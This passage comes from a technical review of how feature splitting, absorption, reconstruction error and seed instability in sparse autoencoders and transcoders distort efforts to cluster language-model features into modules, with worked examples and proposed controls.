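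Another control would be a re-initialised model. The neurons need no training, but the researcher would have to train a new dictionary on the random model, because the old one describes activations that no longer occur. If the feature graph kept most of its advantage there, it would probably come from the text or from dictionary training.

A network with known modules would also be useful. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) describes an experiment with two parallel modules, joined by an adjustable number of connections and trained to compare whether two digits are odd or even. With few connections, the modules specialised. A clustering method should recover these modules, and do worse as the number of connections increases.

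Finally, the researcher would intervene on both kinds of group, using prompts that weren't used to find them. They could adjust the interventions until both lower the probability of the intended answer by the same amount, then measure the changes to unrelated predictions. Removing equal numbers of neurons and features wouldn't be enough, because one group could have a larger effect than the other. Random groups with similar total attribution would provide a baseline for these changes. For features, the intervention should leave the reconstruction error in place, so that errors in the dictionary don't count as side effects of the group.

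## What feature splitting and absorption do to the groups

Even a fair comparison with neurons would apply to only one dictionary, because researchers choose how many features a dictionary has and how many can be active at once, whereas a model's neurons are fixed once training ends. A larger or sparser dictionary may replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, or keep the broad feature but have it fail to activate on some inputs it should cover. Either change alters the feature graph, and possibly the modules, even though the language model is the same.

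### How a split breaks up a group

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case of feature splitting from 2023. A small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three such features, one that fired on letters, one on digits and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text.

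Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in an SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens starting with "l" and another on those starting with "L". To detect splits, they trained simple classifiers to recognise a token's first letter from the best single feature, then the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a feature raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by more than 0.03. Sparser SAEs had more splits. The researchers did not consider this a serious problem because a person can easily find both halves of a split, but splits cause more trouble for a clustering algorithm.

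Suppose features P and Q each fire on 100 tokens and share 80 of them. Their Jaccard similarity is 80/120, or 0.67. In a larger dictionary, P splits into two features that fire on 50 tokens each and never together, and each half shares 40 tokens with Q. Each half then scores 40/110, or 0.36, with Q, and 0 with the other half. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the edge between P and Q before the split but removes every edge after it, so the module disappears.

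Splitting does less damage without a threshold, because both halves of P are still linked to Q and Louvain or spectral clustering could put all three together. Correlation thresholds have a similar problem. If P and Q fired on exactly the same tokens, their correlation would be 1, but each half would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with Q, well below the 0.9 that Deng and colleagues required. But a short prompt may involve only one half, and that half's correlation with Q then stays at 1.

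Clarke and colleagues found that clusters become smaller and fewer in wider dictionaries. They call this reassuring because it suggests that researchers can interpret most features in a wide dictionary independently. But splitting could also shrink the clusters by lowering the Jaccard scores of pairs whose relationship in the model hasn't changed. Modules may therefore be harder to find in a wider dictionary, even if single features are easier to interpret.

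### A general feature with gaps

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists and looks normal in most examples. Chanin and colleagues first produced it in an SAE trained on synthetic data with four features whose directions were perpendicular to each other. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, just as the word "short" appears only where "starts with S" is true. The SAE's version of feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was active, and its version of feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two directions.

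The sparsity penalty favours this solution. If both directions have length 1, representing them separately takes two activations of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along their sum needs one activation of √2, or about 1.41, and reconstructs the vector just as well.

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. In one layer-3 SAE, feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Instead, feature 1085 fires, as it does on variants of "short". The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly as feature 6510 does when active, so it adds a similar amount of the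 "starts with S" direction.

Ablating feature 1085, the feature for "short", reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect, so the feature was supplying the first-letter information.

To measure how often this happens, they looked for tokens that the linear classifier got right but on which none of the SAE's features for that letter activated. They counted such a token as absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the classifier's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the classifier got right. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and every SAE they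 tested showed some absorption.

The evidence for absorption comes from spelling, where it is unusually easy to tell when a general feature should fire. The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features together absorb the general one or where the general feature still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

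Absorption reduces co-activation between a general feature and a specific one. In another invented example, the general feature should fire on 100 tokens, including all 20 on which the specific feature fires. After absorption, the general feature fires only on the other 80, so the overlap drops from 20 tokens to none. The table compares this example with the split above, assuming a text of 10,000 tokens.

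| Measure | P and Q | Half of P and Q | General and specific, no absorption | General and specific, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.45 | about 0 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 6.3 bits | 6.3 bits | 6.6 bits | minus infinity |

The overlap coefficient and pointwise mutual information don't change when P splits evenly, so they are safer than Jaccard if splitting is the main worry. However, splitting also creates more rare features, for which pointwise mutual information is unreliable. Neither measure helps with absorption, because no formula can recover an overlap that the dictionary has removed.

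### Larger dictionaries also recombine features

If larger dictionaries only split features, merging the pieces could undo the splitting. Leask and colleagues tested how features change with dictionary size by moving them between SAEs, a method they call SAE stitching. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each.

Leask and colleagues added each feature of a 1,536-feature SAE to a 768-feature SAE and measured the reconstruction error. Features whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so they seemed to carry new information. There were 657 of these, or 43 per cent, including one for "make sure". The others tended to increase the error because they duplicated information in the smaller SAE, so they had to replace similar features there. When the two SAEs were the same size,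 only 6 per cent of features fell below the cutoff, so most of the new features come from the larger size, not from retraining.

Some of the replacement features resembled several features in the smaller SAE at once, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same square with a single feature. This is sparser, but the larger dictionary has no separate feature for blue.

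Combined features are awkward to group. Suppose colours and shapes have perpendicular directions of equal length. Then "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with both "blue circle" and "red square", and 0 with "red circle". With three colours and three shapes, grouping the nine combined features by colour gives a Q of 0.17, and so does grouping them by shape. Both groupings are sensible, but an algorithm that puts each feature in only one group can return only one of them.

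Leask and colleagues' other method, the meta-SAE, allows overlapping groups. It is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, so it represents each feature as a sum of a few meta-features. They trained one with 2,304 meta-features on a dictionary of 49,152 features. It split the "Albert Einstein" feature into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

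Each meta-feature defines a group of features that share a component. Each feature uses about four meta-features, so the Einstein feature, for example, can belong to several groups. The groups contain about 85 features on average.

The meta-SAE explained 55.47 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. To test the descriptions, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature out of five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The four wrong options were random features, so this shows that meta-features capture the general subject, but it is an easier test than telling Einstein from another German physicist.

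### Small edges that fall below the cutoff

Splitting can also remove edges from an attribution graph. Suppose feature P contributes 0.08 to a later feature, and a researcher deletes every edge below 0.05. If P splits into two features that each contribute 0.04, the researcher deletes both edges, even though their total contribution is still 0.08.

This can happen if the two halves sometimes fire on the same token, or if the researcher averages edges over many prompts and each half is active on only some of them. If the halves never fire together, it can't happen on a single token, because the active half carries the full 0.08. Pruning by rank has the same problem, since each half ranks lower than the original feature did. The simplest precaution is to add up the edges of closely related features before pruning, because supernodes formed afterwards can't include edges that have already been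 removed.

Absorption moves an edge instead of dividing it. For most words starting with S, the graph would show the "starts with S" feature contributing to the answer "S", but for "short" it would show the "short" feature contributing directly. Both graphs correctly identify what the SAE's features contribute, but someone comparing them might conclude that the model spells "short" by a different mechanism.

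Interventions have the same problem. Removing the "starts with S" feature would probably leave the model able to spell "short", which could be mistaken for evidence that the feature is mislabeled. Absorption may also be one reason why removing a component leaves part of a concept behind, as happened with "fish" in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

### Which measures reunite the pieces

Splitting and absorption do the most damage to measures based on features firing on the same token. Clustering by decoder direction reunites split features better. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that when a punctuation feature splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, each still contains the general punctuation direction. If the shared and specific parts are perpendicular and equally long, any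 two of these features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though they never fire together.

Decoder clustering is less reliable for absorption. In the synthetic example of Chanin and colleagues, the general feature and the one that absorbed it have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The real features for "starts with S" and "short" are much less similar. If the S direction is all they share, their similarity is the product of their similarities to that direction, about 0.6 × 0.12, or 0.07. Decoder clustering could miss a similarity that small, because random directions in this model typically reach about 0.02 and a large dictionary has many pairs well above that.

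Grouping by output effects works if the pieces change the prediction in the same way. The features for "short" and "starts with S" both promote "S" when the prompt asks for a first letter, so their effects would look similar on those prompts. In ordinary text, the "short" feature presumably has other effects, so the grouping depends on the choice of prompts. ADAG would still tend to separate the two features because it also requires similar triggers.

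Coarse time windows regroup features that split by token. For example, commas and full stops never share a token, but both appear in almost every block of 256 tokens. The lobes of Gemma 2 2B should therefore be fairly robust to this kind of splitting. A mathematics feature that splits into algebra and geometry is harder to regroup, because these topics often appear in different documents. Coarse windows also link the split features to everything else in the same text, so they can recover a broad topic but not a precise module.

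The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues used would be good for testing these measures, because they cover the same layer at eight dictionary sizes. One could cluster the features of a small SAE, find the most similar features in a larger one, and check whether features from the same group are still grouped together. A group that persists across dictionary sizes would be much stronger evidence for a module than a high Q at one size.

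### When the whole group is one feature

Reuniting features can also produce a group that looks like a module but may be a single feature that the SAE has cut into pieces. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need at least two dimensions instead of a single direction. For example, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, so each day's position depends on two coordinates.

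A group of features spanning two dimensions could just be two ordinary features, so Engels and colleagues define when a feature is irreducible. It must be impossible to rotate and shift the coordinates so that the feature separates into either of the following:

- **Independent parts.** Latitude and longitude are an example, if knowing one says nothing about the other.
- **Parts that don't occur together.** An example is a set of dog breeds in which each breed has its own direction.

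Each condition has its own score. The separability index is the amount of information one coordinate carries about the other, measured at the rotation where that amount is smallest. For points on a circle, it is always above zero, because knowing the horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical ones. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band. In synthetic tests, the band held 64 per cent of the points for a reducible feature and 18 per cent for an irreducible one. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

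Engels and colleagues searched for candidates by using spectral clustering to sort about 25,000 SAE features from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters, based on their decoder directions. They then reconstructed the model's activations from each cluster's features alone and scored the result. The cluster for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for months ranked 28th, and the one for years of the twentieth century ranked 15th.

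They also trained small SAEs on points from a circle. With ten features, the SAE spread them around the circle and used only some of them for each point. The feature directions were arbitrary because a circle has no natural starting point. If the features active for each point are neighbours, their co-activation graph would resemble the ring in the Jacobian example. Decoder clustering keeps the ring whole if it puts all of the circle's features in one cluster. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE on two circles in separate planes, spectral clustering recovered both planes exactly.

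The circles also affect the model's answers. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and it answered 31 correctly. They then moved the representation of the day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about that day.

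At layer 8, the plane found by clustering SAE features worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the days. Intervening on the fitted plane left the original answer's logit an average of 2.58 below the new answer's, compared with 2.01 for the SAE plane. When the team applied both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

The features in the weekday group are more like labels placed around a circle than separate components that work together, and another SAE could place the labels elsewhere. The group could still easily pass all three tests for a module, because its features are close together, they have a clear shared role, and intervening on them changes the answer as predicted. A researcher who wants to count modules or describe their parts should therefore also run an irreducibility test.

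The test examines only two dimensions at a time, and because it is statistical, a high score doesn't show that the model uses the feature as a unit. GPT-2, for example, has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters in Mistral 7B and found no clear cases besides days and months. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

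Clarke and colleagues grouped features by co-activation instead and found groups that also span interpretable subspaces. In one GPT-2 group, one feature identifies the day of the week and another detects whether the token begins with a space. These look like two ordinary features that combine, since any weekday can appear with or without a space. In another group, combinations of features seem to track a token's position in a string, which is a better candidate for a single multi-dimensional feature. Plots of both groups could look orderly, so an orderly plot isn't enough to tell a multi-dimensional feature from ordinary features that combine.

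### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

Bussmann and colleagues try to prevent absorption during training. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the features of the smaller ones. Its loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + auxiliary loss

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction that uses only the first m features. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a general feature for female words, and a larger dictionary adds a specific feature for the name "Lily". The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "Lily" without the specific feature, so training favors a general feature that keeps firing on the name. In ordinary SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, a general feature for female words fired on "Lily" in a dictionary of 300 features but not in one of 1,000.

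On synthetic data with a known hierarchy, parent features in the Matryoshka SAE stayed active alongside their children, while those in an ordinary SAE turned off when a child was active. Parent and child also had very similar decoder directions in the ordinary SAE, but nearly perpendicular ones in the Matryoshka SAE, as in the data.

This reverses the earlier advice for grouping. Co-activation can now link a parent to its child, while clustering by decoder direction may separate them. Whether co-activation links them still depends on the similarity formula. In the example with 100 and 20 tokens, restoring the overlap raises the Jaccard similarity only from 0 to 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 would still delete the edge. The overlap coefficient returns to 1, so the same threshold would keep it.

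*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less feature splitting, absorption and combining than other designs, but they don't guarantee the same features in every training run.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build in the hierarchy more directly by assigning each child feature to a parent and letting it fire only when that parent fires. They warn that co-activation alone is poor evidence of a hierarchy. In one of their SAEs, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. By the overlap coefficient, the political feature would be a perfect child of the time feature.

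Their solution is to require that both features also point towards the child's concept. They train a linear classifier to detect when the child fires, take its direction d*, and score the pair by

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

The score is low if either decoder direction is not very similar to d*, which rules out the political feature. Tree SAEs had many more pairs that met both conditions than other SAEs did, though Tree SAE training encourages both conditions.

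Each branch of a Tree SAE is already a candidate module, so no clustering is needed. Clustering the features by co-activation would be partly circular, because the training rule forces parents and children to fire together. Children also aren't initially assigned to parents by meaning. When a child feature has been inactive for more than 10 million tokens, the procedure can move it to a parent with a high accumulated reconstruction loss, and later training has to make the pair meaningful.

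A single parent feature may also not control its whole family. In a small Pythia model, *HiPACE* (2026) found that parent and child directions had comparable causal effects, which suggests intervening on the subspace they share. *HiPACE* uses "absorption" for a different problem, in which a dictionary represents fruit in general but not apples and pears separately. A tree also allows only one parent per feature, so "Albert Einstein" could go under scientists or Germany, but not both.

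## What reconstruction error and retraining do to the groups

Splitting and absorption affect how a dictionary divides up what it captures. Every dictionary also misses part of the activation, and a feature graph can't properly show influence that passes through the missing part. Retraining on the same model and text from different random starting weights can also give a noticeably different dictionary, and a group that depends on those starting weights is hardly a module of the model.

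### A link that runs through the error

Co-activation graphs have no nodes for reconstruction error, so if the dictionary lacks a feature for a concept, the graph has no node for that concept and no sign that one is missing. Attribution graphs do include error nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains that these are source nodes, like the nodes for the prompt's tokens, so they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The graph therefore shows what an error contributes to later features but not what caused it.

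Suppose feature A is active before an MLP block, and the MLP turns it into an output that activates feature B in a later layer. The transcoder misses this step, so the result ends up in the error, E. In the model, A affects E and E affects B, but the attribution graph has only the edge from E to B, so A and B look unrelated.

To see how this affects modularity, suppose A belongs to one triangle of features, B belongs to another, and every edge has weight 1.

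| Graph | Links involving the error | Best Q |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the model | A–E and E–B | 0.37 |
| Attribution graph | E–B only | 0.49 |
| Attribution graph without error nodes | none | 0.50 |

The error makes the graph look more modular than the model is, and keeping the error node barely helps. The graph can also look less modular than the model, because one error node combines everything the transcoder missed at that point. If two unrelated omissions feed A and B, the same node has an edge to each triangle, and Q falls to 0.37 even though the triangles are independent. Replacement and completeness scores measure how much influence comes from errors, but not whether that influence crosses a boundary between groups.

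An intervention can reveal the hidden link if the original model computes the result. Suppose B receives 0.4 from its own group and 0.6 through E, and a researcher removes A.

| What computes the MLP's output | Input to B before | Input to B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Transcoder plus the stored error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Transcoder alone | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

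Adding the stored error makes the transcoder's output match the MLP's exactly, but only on the original input. Once A is removed, the stored error is out of date but still affects B. The safest approach is to keep the error at the layer where the features are removed and let the original model compute everything after it.

Some experiments, including those of Deng and colleagues, instead replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The right baseline is then the model with the reconstruction in place and all features intact. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 90 per cent in the original model, 70 per cent with the reconstruction and 50 per cent after a group is also removed, removing the group accounts for 20 of the 40 points lost.

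### What the dictionary misses

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of an SAE's error one can predict from the activation itself. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and looked for the matrix M that gives the best approximation

x − x̂ ≈ Mx

where x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. They fitted M on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, it explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear fit explaining 70 to 95 per cent of its variance.

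If a dictionary lacks features for certain directions, the parts of the activation along those directions remain in the error, and a linear map can pick them out. The linearly predictable error may therefore consist largely of features that the SAE hasn't learned yet. Wider dictionaries had less of this error. In middle layers, the remaining, nonlinear error stayed about the same as the dictionary grew, as long as the number of active features per token was fixed. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear error.

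Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features were slightly less interpretable. These differences are modest but fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. The nonlinear part still matters to the model, because adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

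A wider dictionary should therefore supply some of the missing nodes in a feature graph, but probably not all of them. Small and large SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. A group of features for those tokens could be incomplete at every dictionary size, so finding the same group in small and large dictionaries wouldn't show that it is complete.

There is also some direct evidence of links into the error. In Gemma 2 9B, the SAE outputs of earlier components predicted up to about 10 per cent of the error at layer 20. This doesn't prove that the earlier features caused the error, but it suggests a way to estimate the missing edge from A to E.

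### Is the error worse than noise?

According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions increased the model's prediction loss more than random changes of the same size did, but the effect disappeared in follow-up work that used a more realistic baseline, the difference between two real activations.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), Lee and Heimersheim scaled the reconstruction errors up and down and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The errors of ordinary SAEs had much the same effect as random changes that resemble the variation in real activations. The errors of SAEs trained end to end, meaning trained to preserve the model's predictions, had little effect when small, but the effect grew rapidly as the errors got larger. So ordinary SAE errors don't seem to be especially harmful for their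 size, but size alone is a poor guide to an error's effect.

Reconstruction is an even less reliable guide to whether a transcoder's links are right. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of an MLP in Gemma 3 4B with that of its transcoder and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The features that match individual neurons gave about 0.3 on their own, while the rest gave about 0.05.

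They also looked at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble a neuron, which they take as preliminary evidence that the links across layers aren't faithful to the model. If so, an attribution graph can have low error and still group features by connections the model doesn't have.

### How many features come back

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether features survive retraining by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

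SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 30 per cent of their features for Llama 3 8B (131,000 features per SAE) and 42 per cent for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model (about 33,000). With nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Many of these unmatched features had good descriptions, so a feature that is easy to describe may be missing from an SAE trained with another seed.

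Wider dictionaries and more active features per token both reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied the number of active features per token, training three SAEs on the smallest Pythia model at each of three settings. With 64 active features per token, 64 per cent of features had a match in both other runs. The figure was 56 per cent with 128 active features and 3 per cent with 256. With 256, most features never fired, and only about 16 per cent of those that did were stable.

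For transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of different widths on one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the transcoder | Found again with another seed | Of these, matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The shared portion falls from about 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. The number of shared features levels off close to 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if one counts positive and negative activations separately. Most features in a module from the widest transcoder would probably not appear in a second run.

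This may be partly because many features hardly move during training. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, those that didn't match neurons still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting directions, compared with close to zero for those that did.

### Good reconstruction comes first

Longer training helps, but reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much training is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. The results below are for one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

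| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but most features still pointed in noticeably different directions. This experiment varies the amount of data, so it doesn't directly test the effect of seeds. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights.

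*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a more extreme case in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. A researcher who stops training when the error levels off may therefore cluster features that haven't settled.

### Different features in the same region

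Longer training does not remove all of the instability. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. After training on 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent were still unstable.

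The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns, such as fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Instability is therefore less of a concern for modules built around features with large effects than for modules found by co-activation, which can give a feature many edges whether or not the feature affects the output.

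The unstable features changed from run to run but occupied the same region of activation space. The directions that best summarised them in one run did about as well in the others. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE learns a different set of axes for the same region, much as one can describe positions on a map using north and east or any other pair of perpendicular directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen in synthetic data with 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and another 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, while a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable feature in a real model. The region they found in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the full space, so many different modules could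 fit inside it, and recovering the region doesn't identify any one of them.

If features share a region, even a stable feature's match might only be the nearest direction in a crowded area. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the features fire. In the two settings where most features were stable, matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the second-best matches had a median of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest for features with many close neighbours. This is evidence against treating stable features as arbitrary directions in a shared region. The check can't be applied to unstable features, because they have no match.

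### Why a group could outlast its features

If different dictionaries divide the same region in different ways, the group could be more stable than its members. Suppose month names account for 90 tokens in a text. One dictionary has three features for them, each firing on a different 30 tokens. A second dictionary also divides them among three features of 30 tokens, but each of these shares 10 tokens with each feature in the first. Any two features from different dictionaries then have a Jaccard similarity of 10/50, or 0.2, while the two groups cover the same 90 tokens and have a similarity of 1.

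*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that broad semantic clusters may be more consistent across seeds than individual features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match rate of 93.3 per cent for an SAE with only 15 features, trained with five seeds. This supports the suggestion only indirectly, because the SAE learns 15 broad categories without clustering narrow features.

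That step could make groups less stable. If 30 per cent of features recur, independently of each other, only 9 per cent of pairs consist of two recurring features. A clustering algorithm works with pairs, so most of its input could change even when a fair number of features recur. If the three features for months activate on separate tokens, measuring co-activation on single tokens would miss the group in both dictionaries, just as it misses split features.

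### Clustering two dictionaries

One can test this directly by finding the groups twice:

1. Train two dictionaries with different seeds on the same layer and data, and continue until the overlap between their features stops rising.
2. Build a graph for each one and cluster it separately, using the same method and settings.
3. On new text, record what share of each token's feature activity belongs to each group.
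4. Pair the groups one to one so that their activity across tokens agrees as closely as possible.
5. Shuffle features between groups, swapping only those that fire about equally often, then repeat the pairing to find the agreement expected by chance.

No published study appears to have run this test.

The third step uses shares of activity because a large group will have some feature active on almost every token, so two large groups would appear to cover the same text regardless of what their features respond to. The shuffling gives a baseline for groups of the same sizes. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly compares stability scores with those of random dictionaries. Clustering one dictionary twice would give an upper limit on agreement, since groups can't be expected to agree better across dictionaries than across runs of the algorithm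 on the same dictionary.

A high score could still come entirely from the stable features. To check, a researcher could repeat the comparison using only the features that have no match in the other dictionary. If their groups still agree, the groups are stable even though the individual features are not. A model with random weights would again be a useful control.

The researcher should also remove each matched pair in turn and compare the changes in the model's predictions. Even then, two dictionaries can give matching results because they omit the same things. If both leave the link between A and B in the reconstruction error, both will put A and B in separate groups, and retraining will make the false boundary look more reliable.
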